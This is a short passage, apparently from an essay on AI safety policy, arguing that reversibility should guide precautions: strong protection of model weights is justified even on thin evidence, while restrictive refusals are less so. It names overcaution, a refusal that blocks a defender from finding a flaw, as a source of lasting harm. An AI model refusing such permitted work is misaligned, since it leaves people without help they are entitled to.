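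The disagreement depends largely on which mistakes a developer can reverse. Anthropic can switch off a classifier that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't recover model weights after someone has stolen and copied them. This difference is a good argument for strong security even when evidence of danger is thin, but a weaker one for restricting what users can do, because a refusal that stops a defender from finding a flaw can also lead to permanent damage.
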